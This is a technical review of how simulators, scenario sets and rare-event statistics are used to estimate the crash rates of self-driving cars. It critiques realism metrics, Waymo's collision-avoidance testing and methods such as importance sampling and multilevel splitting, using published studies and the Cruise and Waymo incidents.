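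Some variation in a simulator can make a policy look safer than it is. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually places in a scene. If the pedestrian at a crossing never appears, the car drives through at full speed and the safety cost is 0. In the results, that run looks the same as one in which the policy handled the pedestrian perfectly.

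Real driving varies too, so a developer who wants a crash rate should average over many runs rather than try to eliminate all variation.

### Scoring simulated road users

The other drivers in a simulation are the hardest part to check, because there is no single correct way for them to behave. Rahmani and colleagues explain that hand-written rules for following other cars and changing lanes reproduce overall traffic patterns but not the variety of individual drivers. Researchers have therefore turned to models that learn from recorded traffic, and many compare them on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge.

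In the challenge, a model receives about a second of a real recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The scoring program then measures features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, and whether a vehicle collided or left the road. For each feature it estimates how probable the recorded value x was, given the spread of simulated values:

score = exp(average of ln p(x))

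The realism score is a weighted average of these feature scores, from 0 to 1. A model scores well if what really happened usually falls within the range of what it simulated.

Such a score is weak for safety work, and the collision feature shows this most clearly. Almost no vehicle in the recordings collides. If the simulated vehicles collide in 5% of runs, the model gives the recorded outcome, no collision, a probability of 0.95, so the feature score is about 0.95. If they collide in 0.005% of runs, the score is about 0.99995. Cutting the crash rate a thousandfold adds only 0.05 to one of several features. A model whose vehicles can never collide would score 1 on this feature, although its crash rate of zero is also wrong.

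Rare behaviour that leads to crashes has just as little influence on the score. Suppose one driver in 10,000 runs a red light, and the model makes this a hundred times too rare. The average log-probability for that behaviour falls by less than 0.0005, so the score falls by less than 0.05%. But the policy under test now meets only a hundredth as many red-light runners as it would on the road, which creates false confidence.

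*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the realism score and collision rate for several versions of learned traffic.

| Traffic model | Realism score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.763 | 5.5% |
| CAT-K | 0.765 | 4.7% |
| CAT-K, with rules that steer it away from bad moves | 0.761 | 4.2% |

The version with the fewest collisions has the lowest realism score. All three versions collide far too often. American police record 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. At that rate, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour has about one chance in five million of crashing in eight seconds. Even if the percentages refer to whole scenes with 50 moving cars each, they are more than 4,000 times too high. Some of the collisions are probably slight overlaps between the boxes that represent the cars, but these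 overlaps can't plausibly explain the gap.

The strange behaviour comes partly from the recordings. A driver ahead may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors cannot see, so the model learns to stop for no apparent reason. If the policy under test runs into the back of a car that stopped this way, the simulator counts the collision against the policy, though a real driver would rarely have provoked it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a second network to recognise implausible moves and make them less likely. This reduced collisions by 31%, but the remaining rate is still far from any real-world rate.

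NeuralNDE, which researchers at the University of Michigan published in 2023, simulates human traffic at a roundabout in Ann Arbor. One network proposes how each vehicle moves, and another corrects moves that would lead to a collision. A third component lets some of the dangerous moves through, and the researchers adjusted how often it does so until the simulated crashes and near misses matched local records.

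This produces traffic with roughly the right number of crashes, which a high realism score does not guarantee. But the match is partly built in, because the model was tuned partly to match the crash rate. The method also needs local crash data, so a developer cannot simply move the model to another junction. The crash records describe collisions between human drivers, so they don't show how often the same drivers would hit an automated car that brakes earlier or hesitates longer than they expect.

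### Waabi's 99.7%

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the best-known realism figure for a complete simulator. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a score of 99.7% for the company's simulator, Waabi World. To obtain it, Waabi recorded its truck on real roads and rebuilt each scene digitally, including the other vehicles, the weather and the road surface. The same software release then drove the rebuilt scene, typically for some tens of seconds, and the company compared the two paths:

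realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun makes a good case for comparing individual drives rather than overall statistics. A simulated truck and a real one could brake hard equally often for different reasons. The simulated truck might detect nonexistent pedestrians in crowded streets, while the real one might misclassify pieces of tyre on the motorway as obstacles. The totals would match even though the simulator had reproduced none of the real failures, but comparing individual drives would reveal the mismatch.

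The percentage is harder to interpret because Waabi doesn't state what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.8 metres from its real path on average and still score 99.7%. An error of 1.8 metres along the road is a timing difference of 0.06 seconds and usually harmless, but the same error sideways would put a 2.6-metre-wide truck well over the line of a 3.7-metre lane.

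An average can also hide a few very poor matches. If 99 drives score 99.9% and one scores 80%, the mean is still 99.7%, and that one drive might be the only one in which the real truck had to brake for an emergency. Waabi shows five examples, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%. They are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit, which the truck completed without trouble. Most competent simulators should put the truck near its real path in such driving, because the policy has a wide margin and small errors in the simulated sensors or brakes don't change what it does.

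Waabi's 99.7% figure is evidence that the simulated truck followed nearly the same path as the real one in the situations the company compared. It does not mean that the simulator predicts 99.7% of crashes, or that its crash rate is within 0.3% of the real rate. Urtasun calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving faithfully, but the company gives neither the number of paired drives nor any crash outcomes. To support a claim about crashes, Waabi would have to report how often the two trucks agreed when the real one came close to a collision, including in encounters staged safely on a test track.

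## Which situations are tested and how often they occur

Even a perfect simulator gives a misleading crash rate if developers run the wrong mix of situations in it. They take scenarios mainly from crash records, recorded driving, expert analysis and automated search, and each source exaggerates some dangers and misses others.

### Where scenarios come from

Crash records show which situations hurt people. For the best-documented crashes, investigators reconstruct how each vehicle moved in the last few seconds before impact, and developers can replay the crash in simulation with a policy replacing one of the drivers. Collections of reconstructed crashes over-represent severe ones, as Olleja (2026) explains in the doctoral thesis *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*. For example, investigators for the German database GIDAS reconstruct only crashes that injured someone.

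Recorded driving has the opposite bias. SHRP2, an American naturalistic driving study, covers more than 3,000 volunteers, and the German highD dataset covers 110,000 vehicles that drones filmed on motorways. Such recordings show precisely how people drive, but they contain few crashes or none and can miss whole types of danger. For example, a drone films a car speeding towards the end of a traffic jam only if it is hovering over that spot at the time.

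Engineers can also construct scenarios by combining types of road user, manoeuvres and road features. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's engineers do this. They remove combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two cars turning right from opposite directions. This method can produce situations that nobody has recorded, but it does not estimate how often they occur.

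Automated search is the quickest way to find failures. A program varies the weather, the road and the other vehicles' movements and keeps the combinations that bring the policy closest to a crash. The results over-represent the kinds of situations the program was searching for and can include only situations the simulator can produce.

### Generated crashes compared with recorded ones

Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi measured this distortion in *Synthetic vs. Real* by comparing 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real collisions of automated cars reported to the California DMV. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public collection that a search program generated on a map of San Francisco.

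| Feature of the collision | Generated | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 49% | 5% |
| Darkness, with street lights | 50% | 33% |
| Rear-end collision | 41% | 63% |
| Sideswipe | 35% | 17% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 10% | 0.4% |

The program simulated only clear and rainy weather, and ran each equally often. Half the collisions happened in rain because half the runs were rainy, and the even split suggests that rain made little difference to the simulated car.

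The recorded collisions are also an imperfect standard. San Francisco had rain on about 19% of days in 2023, so companies may have tested less in wet weather. Only one of the 282 collisions involved a pedestrian, so a test set with the same proportions would contain almost no pedestrians, although they are especially likely to die when a car hits them. It makes more sense to keep the generated pedestrian scenarios and correct for how often they occur.

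Song and colleagues also found that the generated collisions, considered individually, mostly resembled recorded ones. But the comparison used only five features, which did not include speed.

Olleja's work does cover speed. It tested whether recorded driving that lacks crashes could be used to generate them. In scenes where the car in front braked, the researchers deleted the following driver's reaction and kept that car at constant speed until it hit the one in front. The generated crashes had lower impact speeds than those in the German reconstructions, even though deleting the reaction ought to produce something close to a worst case, since most real drivers brake at least a little.

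The difference distorted the estimated benefit of a safety system. A simulated emergency braking system prevented 84% of the reconstructed crashes, 91% of those generated from SHRP2 near-crashes and 97% of those generated from ordinary motorway driving. A developer who relied on the motorway set would expect 3% of crashes to remain instead of 16%, underestimating them about fivefold.

One reason is that in more than half of the reconstructed crashes, the car in front was already stopped or moving slowly, rather than braking, when the other car ran into it at speed. The researchers had used only scenes with a braking car in front, so they could not generate these crashes. However, the reconstructions exclude crashes without injuries, so the average real crash is probably milder than the average reconstructed one.

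### From a test set to a rate per mile

The collision rate over a set of scenarios depends on how many scenarios of each type the developer included. In an invented example, a developer tests two versions of a policy on 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenario | Tests | Collisions, old version | Collisions, new version | Encounters per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in sharply | 500 | 5 | 10 | 200 |
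| Another car runs a red light | 500 | 50 | 25 | 2 |

The update nearly doubles the expected crash rate, even though it lowers the share of tests that end in a collision from 5.5% to 3.5%. To get a rate per mile, the developer multiplies each collision probability by the exposure in the last column and adds the results. This gives 200 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.2 expected crashes per million miles for the old version and 200 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 4.1 for the new one. The rate rises because the update makes the common conflict more dangerous and only the rare one safer.

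Exposures are hard to measure for the conflicts that matter most. Before starting its driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo recorded driving there and found conflicts too rare to count, so its engineers counted the conditions that lead to them. Pedestrians were eight to nine times as common as in Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where Waymo already operated, and scooter and skateboard riders who passed both close and fast were 17 times as common. A policy with the same test results in Chandler and the new areas could therefore have very different crash rates per mile.

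Developers who know the exposures can also run rare scenarios more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards.

### Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing

Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing checks whether the car handles emergencies at least as well as an attentive human driver would. Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, because it does not use them to estimate a crash rate.

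The testing covers conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Most scenarios begin on a test track, where drivers act out the encounter safely while the car's sensors record it. Engineers can then change the other vehicle's position or speed in the recording to make the conflict urgent. The set for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

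Waymo runs each new software release through every scenario in simulation and does the same with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a model of a human driver. The scenarios are sorted into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, a release must have no more collisions and no higher risk of serious injury than NIEON in each group. It must also match NIEON across all vehicle conflicts combined and across all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. The release for San Francisco and Phoenix passed.

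The collision count excludes impacts to the rear of the car and impacts while it is stationary. The method also does not account for any further crash that the car causes by braking or swerving, because predicting one would require a model of how other people react.

Waymo deliberately favours borderline conflicts, because engineers can learn little about whether the policy is better or worse from a scenario where NIEON always avoids a crash or can never avoid one. They check that NIEON crashes significantly more often when they slow its reactions, and they add scenarios to any group where it doesn't. This makes the pass mark more informative, but it also makes the mix of scenarios even less like everyday driving.

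### The attentive driver as a pass mark

The difficulty of the test depends on how fast NIEON reacts. Its response time is a straight-line function of how long the surprising event takes to unfold:

response time = intercept + slope × duration of the event

Waymo fitted this line to recordings of drivers who had their eyes on the road. Waymo also chooses the intercept, and uses a stricter value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. At 14 metres per second, adding 0.2 seconds to the intercept means NIEON travels 2.8 metres further before it reacts, which could turn a failed test into a pass. NIEON also has an advantage over any human driver, because the program tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turns out best.

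NIEON also copies the tested car's behaviour before the conflict, as Waymo acknowledges, so the comparison covers only the emergency reaction. For example, if a policy passes a parked van at 14 metres per second and a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car needs 21 metres to stop, given a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared. NIEON starts at the same speed, so it hits the pedestrian too, and the policy is no worse than the pass mark. A careful driver who had slowed to 9 metres per second would have stopped in 10.3 metres.

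In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo says ReD can also show how a competent driver avoids getting into conflicts. That would expose the policy's mistake at the van if ReD also drove the approach in the test.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver predicts many ways the other vehicle might move, giving more weight to those that follow traffic rules. It keeps its current plan while that plan seems likely to turn out well. When a collision starts to look likely, a measure of "surprise" builds up at every step. Once the total passes a threshold, the driver compares new combinations of braking and steering and picks the one with the best expected result.

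The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two situations: a car in front brakes, or an oncoming car drifts into the driver's lane. They then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection. In one version of the oncoming-car test, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When the researchers let it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

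That setting would determine which policies pass. A policy that crashed in 70% of such encounters would pass if compared with the standard model but fail if compared with the version that plans more. Schumann and colleagues chose the standard setting to imitate human limitations, which is reasonable for a psychological model. But a model that accurately imitates people in a driving simulator isn't necessarily the "careful, competent" driver that Waymo wants as a benchmark.

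The published model also uses traffic norms that the researchers wrote separately for each situation, so running thousands of varied scenarios would need a more general version. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can examine these choices.

Regulators face the same problem. A United Nations regulation on automated driving includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes are avoidable. Olleja tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One model reacted half a second later than the real drivers on average and crashed in three of the cases. The other reacted 0.7 seconds earlier than the drivers, sometimes before the car cutting in had moved much sideways. The comparison is slightly unfair to the slower model, because near-crashes include only drivers who reacted in time. Even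 so, a policy could pass when judged against one model and fail when judged against the other.

### Whether the scenario database converges

Waymo keeps adding scenarios to its database as its cars meet new situations. In the 2026 version of the Collision Avoidance Testing paper, Kusano says the database "converges to a representative set" of conflicts started by others.

The 2022 version contains one check of this. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 cases in which another road user had started the conflict, a test driver had taken over from the software, and a simulation without the takeover had ended in a collision. For 106 cases (25%), the database had no matching scenario, so Waymo added new ones. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way.

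If the database is converging, the share of unmatched events should fall from one review to the next. Checking this would take a series of reviews, not just the single figure of 25%.

Even if the share were close to zero, Waymo would know only that new events rarely fall outside the known types, not how often each type occurs or whether its cars handle every variant. Convergence also depends on how broadly the engineers define a type. A type as broad as "a vehicle leaves a driveway" will soon cover almost every such event, including a dangerous variant that nobody has tested. A database that has converged for one city may also be incomplete for the next. When Waymo moved beyond Chandler, it had to add scooter riders who suddenly leave a crosswalk and pedestrians who jump from the back of a double-parked lorry.

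Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much is still missing. If a fleet has recorded N events and N₁ types have appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

P(next event is of an unseen type) ≈ N₁ / N

To see why, we can remove each event from the record in turn and check whether its type appears among the rest. The type is missing only if it occurred once, which is true of N₁ of the N events.

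Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 conflicts and 40 types have appeared once. The chance that the next conflict is of a new type is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. A database that covers 99.6% of conflicts sounds nearly complete. But suppose the policy crashes in 1 in 100,000 conflicts of the types it has seen and in 1 in 1,000 of the others. The crash probability per conflict is

0.996 × 0.00001 + 0.004 × 0.001 = 0.00000996 + 0.000004 = 0.00001396

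The unseen types account for 0.000004 of this, or about 29% of the risk.

The share of risk from unseen types depends heavily on the crash probability in situations the fleet has never met, which nobody can measure in advance. If that probability were 1 in 10,000, the unseen types would account for 4% of the risk, and if it were 1 in 100, they would account for 80%. The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that future conflicts come from the same mix as past ones, which fails when a fleet enters a new city or a new season. Still, a company could publish N₁ and N without revealing any of its scenarios, and this would be more informative than a general claim of convergence.

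### The Cruise crash and the school buses

The Cruise crash of October 2023, in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, shows how a test can include the relevant conflict but miss the most serious harm if it leaves out what the car does after the collision. In a recall notice that November, Cruise told NHTSA that its software could make a car pull over after certain collisions when it should have remained stopped.

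The first impact, with a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into the car's path, was the kind of conflict that Waymo's method covers. The car dragged the pedestrian after it had stopped, so a simulation that ends at the first contact would miss the dragging. Even if the simulation continues, a metric that only records whether a collision happened equals 1 whether the car stays still or drives on with a person underneath. To detect the fault, Cruise would have needed a scenario that continued after the impact and a metric that penalized moving off. No public list of its tests shows whether Cruise had these, or whether it had ever simulated a pedestrian thrown from another lane.

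Waymo's school bus incidents involved no collisions, according to a company statement in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to remain stopped for one. By early December, Texas officials had reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year, according to CBT News's *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

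Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It said updates completed by 17 November had already "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour, but the Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a later one, from 12 January 2026, along with the earlier cases.

A safety cost based on collisions would have been zero in all of these incidents. Collision Avoidance Testing would probably not have caught them either, because the mistake was the car's and a bus stopped with its lights flashing is not making a surprising move. A scenario where a child runs out from behind the bus would count as a conflict, but the car would pass or fail only on how its emergency braking compared with NIEON's, after both had already failed to stop for the bus.

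Waymo also uses other tests, including simulations based on large amounts of recorded driving. It is not publicly known whether these included school buses or, if they did, whether the software passed. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. If the August release introduced the fault, rerunning older school-bus scenarios might have revealed it. But American schools also reopen around August, so an older fault could have become visible then because the cars started to encounter school buses again.

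Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. To check that, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars had encountered and how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses on the same streets. Nineteen violations would be alarming in 200 encounters but might compare well with human driving in 20,000.

At least one of the violations also had a cause outside the car. Investigators found that a mistake by a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, allowed a car to pass a stopped school bus in Austin (School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing*, 2026). A simulation that runs only the car's software, or assumes that the assistant always answers correctly, cannot reproduce that failure, even if it includes many school buses.

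## Estimating the rate of rare crashes in simulation

A developer with a simulator and a realistic mix of situations could run the policy many times and count the crashes, a method called plain Monte Carlo simulation. Enough runs will give the right crash rate for the simulated traffic, but a good driving policy crashes so rarely that this can take centuries of computing. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the same rate with far fewer runs.

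### Plain Monte Carlo

If each run ends in a crash with probability p, the share of N runs that crash has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

If each run has probability p of a crash, the expected number of crashes in N runs is Np, and estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes. If p is one in ten million, that takes a billion runs. At ten seconds per run, a computer that simulates in real time would need 317 years, and a thousand such computers would need about four months. The developer would have to repeat the runs after the next software update. The same calculation determines how many road miles a fleet needs to establish its crash rate, but in a simulator the developer also controls the traffic.

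### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then counts each crash as less than one. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in normal traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, and C(x) the probability that the policy crashes in it. Then

p = Σ P(x) × C(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × C(x)

The two sums are equal because q(x) cancels. The second is an average over runs drawn from the test traffic, with each crash weighted by w(x) = P(x)/q(x). The developer estimates this average by adding the weights of the runs that crashed and dividing by N.

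In an invented example, there are only two kinds of run.

| Situation | Share in normal traffic | Share in the test | Weight | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-in | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 1 in 100 |
| Ordinary driving | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 1 in a million |

The true rate is 11 crashes per million runs, 10 from cut-ins and 1 from ordinary driving. In a test of 100,000 runs, about 500 of the 50,000 cut-ins end in a crash. Each of these crashes is given a weight of 0.002 to correct for the oversampling of cut-ins, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 = 1 cut-in crash per 100,000 runs, or 10 per million. Plain Monte Carlo would need 50 million runs to produce as many cut-in crashes.

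The estimate varies between tests because of the other 50,000 runs. They usually contain no crash, and the estimate is about 10. In one test in twenty, they contain a crash with a weight of almost 2, which counts as much as a thousand cut-in crashes and raises the estimate to 30. The method is unbiased, since the estimates still average 11 over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the test once may get nearly three times the true rate.

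A heavily weighted crash can do more harm when it is missing from the sample, because nothing in the results shows that it is missing. If ordinary driving were ten times as dangerous, the true rate would be 20, but about 61% of tests would still contain no ordinary crash. Their estimate would be 10, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error below 5%.

A run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step, so long drives are more likely to produce large weights. Over 100 steps, a ratio of just 1.1 at each step gives a weight of almost 14,000. One safeguard is to draw some runs from normal traffic, as *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) does. If a tenth of the runs come from normal traffic, no weight can exceed 10. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, since the largest weight in the earlier example was only 2.

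The gains in speed were modest at first. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete driving system on a simulated motorway 2 to 20 times faster than plain Monte Carlo.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. To reach a crash, a run must first come fairly close to one, then closer still. If L₁, L₂ and so on are ever lower values of time to collision (TTC), and the last level L_K is the failure threshold, then

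p = P(TTC < L₁) × P(TTC < L₂ given TTC < L₁) × … × P(TTC < L_K given TTC < L_(K−1))

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) describes a version that chooses the levels as it goes. The program runs a batch of situations from normal traffic and sorts them by their lowest TTC. It discards the safest ones, and the TTC at the cut-off becomes the first level. It replaces the discarded runs with copies of the remaining ones and alters the copies at random, accounting for how likely each situation is in normal traffic. It repeats this until it reaches the failure threshold, then multiplies together the shares of runs that passed each level.

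If one run in ten passes each level, seven levels are enough to reach a probability of one in ten million. In the ideal case, about 6,300 runs per level, or 44,000 in all, would give 10% precision, for which plain Monte Carlo would need a billion runs. Real tests need more than 44,000 because an altered copy resembles its original and adds less information than a fresh run. Splitting continues until the simulated car reaches the failure threshold, whereas extreme value theory extrapolates from near misses.

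Norden and colleagues estimated the failure rate of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, in a CARLA motorway scene with five other vehicles. They counted a time to collision (TTC) below 0.1 seconds as a failure and found about one failure per 10,000 runs, or one per 1,250 miles. For the rarest events, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with plain Monte Carlo. An importance sampler trained on the failures found by splitting reduced the variance about a hundredfold. For events with a TTC above 0.8 seconds, which were not rare, plain Monte Carlo was more efficient than splitting.

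The figure of one in 1,250 miles is for a simulated openpilot that differs from the one customers use. CARLA had no radar model at the time, although most cars with openpilot have radar, and the test left out the system that switches openpilot off when the driver looks away. In failures where low sun blinded the camera, the vision system correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made poor use of that estimate and accelerated into the car.

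Like extreme value theory, splitting can miss crashes that give no warning, such as hitting a pedestrian the policy never detects, because keeping the runs with the lowest TTC doesn't guide the search towards them. The problem grows with the number of things that can vary in a scenario. Engineers consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods, already used similar techniques and named the size of the scenario space as a key limitation.

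### Adaptive stress testing

Some methods search for failures without estimating how often they happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes one that favours extreme disturbances because they are more likely to cause a failure. The crashes it finds may be so improbable that they will never happen on a real road.

Adaptive stress testing looks instead for the most likely failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

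maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t being a failure

where s is the state of the simulation and a is the disturbance at each step, such as sensor noise or another driver's move. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances. At each step its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, and it pays a penalty if the run ends without a failure.

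Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the program added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, while adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences, caused nine collisions in 300 runs, or about 3%.

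All three results come from the same truck software in the same situation, so the last two measure how good each search had become at causing collisions, not the crash rate. The random runs do give a bound on the rate, which by the rule of three is probably below 0.15% of such cut-ins if the position errors are realistic. Warner and colleagues chose the errors as an upper limit for a sensor that meets its specification, and did not measure them on a truck.

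To turn the other two results into a crash rate, the researchers would have to weight each collision to correct for how much more likely the search had made it. These weights would be tiny. Based on the paper's average log-probabilities, the error sequences from adaptive stress testing were hundreds of orders of magnitude less likely than those from the second method. The adaptive stress testing sequences also tended to follow a single pattern, so even correct weights would give the rate of only one kind of failure. That rate would be a lower bound on the overall crash rate, but it wouldn't show how much higher the true rate is.

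This may not matter to an engineer who wants to repair the truck. Of the nine collisions the second method found, the truck could have avoided five by braking, and each of those five points to something the planner could do better.

### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the best-known attempt to both find crashes and estimate their rate. The team trained the surrounding traffic to be dangerous at well-chosen moments. They based normal traffic on recordings of human drivers in Michigan. Ten times a second, a formula identified the vehicle that posed the greatest threat to the test car and the manoeuvre by that vehicle that would endanger the test car most. A neural network then set the probability, from 0.1% to 99.9%, that the vehicle would carry out the manoeuvre. All the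 other vehicles drove normally.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a similar task because crashes were too rare to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every time step at which no vehicle could cause a crash soon, and trained on the rest. In their main experiment, this removed 99.8% of all time steps. The word "dense" in the method's name refers to this filtering.

The researchers kept the estimate unbiased by recording the probability of every manoeuvre in normal and in adversarial traffic and weighting each crash accordingly. This works only if the adversarial traffic can still produce every situation in which the car might crash. The training also penalised crashes with large weights, because these make the estimate erratic. When the network learned only from traffic that it controlled, it could lower this penalty by avoiding crashes that were hard to evaluate, and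 the estimated crash rate was then too low. The researchers corrected this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

In the main experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane motorway. It crashed 1.58 times per ten million drives in normal traffic and 3.21 times per thousand in adversarial traffic, about 20,000 times as often. Estimating the true crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence needed 190 million drives in normal traffic and 91,000 in adversarial traffic, which is 2,100 times fewer. This speed-up is smaller than the increase in crashes because the adversarial crashes are weighted unevenly in the estimate. About 30 equally weighted crashes would give the same precision, but 91,000 adversarial drives contain about 290.

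Feng and colleagues checked for bias by comparing the weighted crash rate with the rate in normal traffic. The two rates agreed, but the 234 million normal drives contained only about 37 crashes, so a bias of 20% or 30% could easily have gone undetected. The theory is a better reason to believe the method is unbiased. In the paper, "unbiased" means that the estimate matches the crash rate in the simulated traffic, not on real roads.

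The reported speed-ups range from about a thousand times to over a hundred thousand. The highest come from physical tests in which a real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove round two Michigan test tracks among virtual cars. Feng and colleagues needed 156 laps on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that reaching the same precision in normal traffic would have taken more than 20 million on each. However, they had simplified the traffic model, because the full one would still have needed around 10,000 laps. The tests included real brakes, steering and delays, but not the car's ability to see other traffic, because it received the virtual cars' positions by radio.

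### The Michigan safety assessment

Some of the same researchers, led by Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, then built a safety test that an outside body could run without access to a company's software. They tried it on a newer version of Autoware in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). One part of the test works like a driving test, with 14 set situations. The other uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in simulated town traffic.

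After about 3,500 simulated laps of the university's test track, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. At that rate, plain Monte Carlo would have reached 10% precision in about 33,000 simulated miles. Importance sampling becomes essential only for much safer systems. For a car that crashed as rarely as human drivers, plain Monte Carlo would need 33 million miles to reach the same precision.

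Safer systems would also be harder to assess with this method. The program chooses which manoeuvres to make more common by estimating how likely each is to cause a crash, using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. If an automated car fails where a human would cope, the program estimates little danger and leaves the traffic unchanged. The resulting crash then has a weight near 1, while crashes that the program provoked may have weights hundreds of times smaller. Like the ordinary-driving crash in the earlier example, such a crash usually doesn't appear in the simulation and distorts the estimate when it does.

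The crash rate also excludes laps on which the car got stuck, yet one of the most useful discoveries was a fault that made Autoware stop permanently inside a roundabout when another car edged in at a particular angle. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Finding it didn't depend on getting the frequency of such encounters right.

The group published a revised version in two papers in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same crash rate from the same number of laps and computing hours, so this appears to be the earlier result and not a replication. Autoware again passed 6 of the 14 set situations, but a different six. It now passed when another car cut in or drifted across from the next lane, and failed when it turned left across traffic or joined a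 roundabout. The researchers changed the number of test cases for three of these four situations. The roundabout had 40 cases both times, but there were no failed cases in 2025 and collisions in 6.7% of tests in 2026, so a pass on a few dozen cases is evidently not very stable.

Both versions gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by anything its cameras and laser scanners might miss. The physical tests were demonstrations. A Tesla passed all ten cases on the track, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% in such cases. The Lincoln drove several laps among virtual cars and had crashes like those in the simulation, but it drove too few laps to estimate a crash rate.

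The traffic model needs the most scrutiny, because normal traffic defines the weights. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that produces crashes by giving every simulated driver a small chance, at each step, of ignoring a nearby vehicle for a while. The researchers repeatedly adjusted these chances until the mix of crashes resembled police records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. As with NeuralNDE, the match is partly built in, because the 2025 paper used the same five years of Michigan records for both the adjustment and the comparison.

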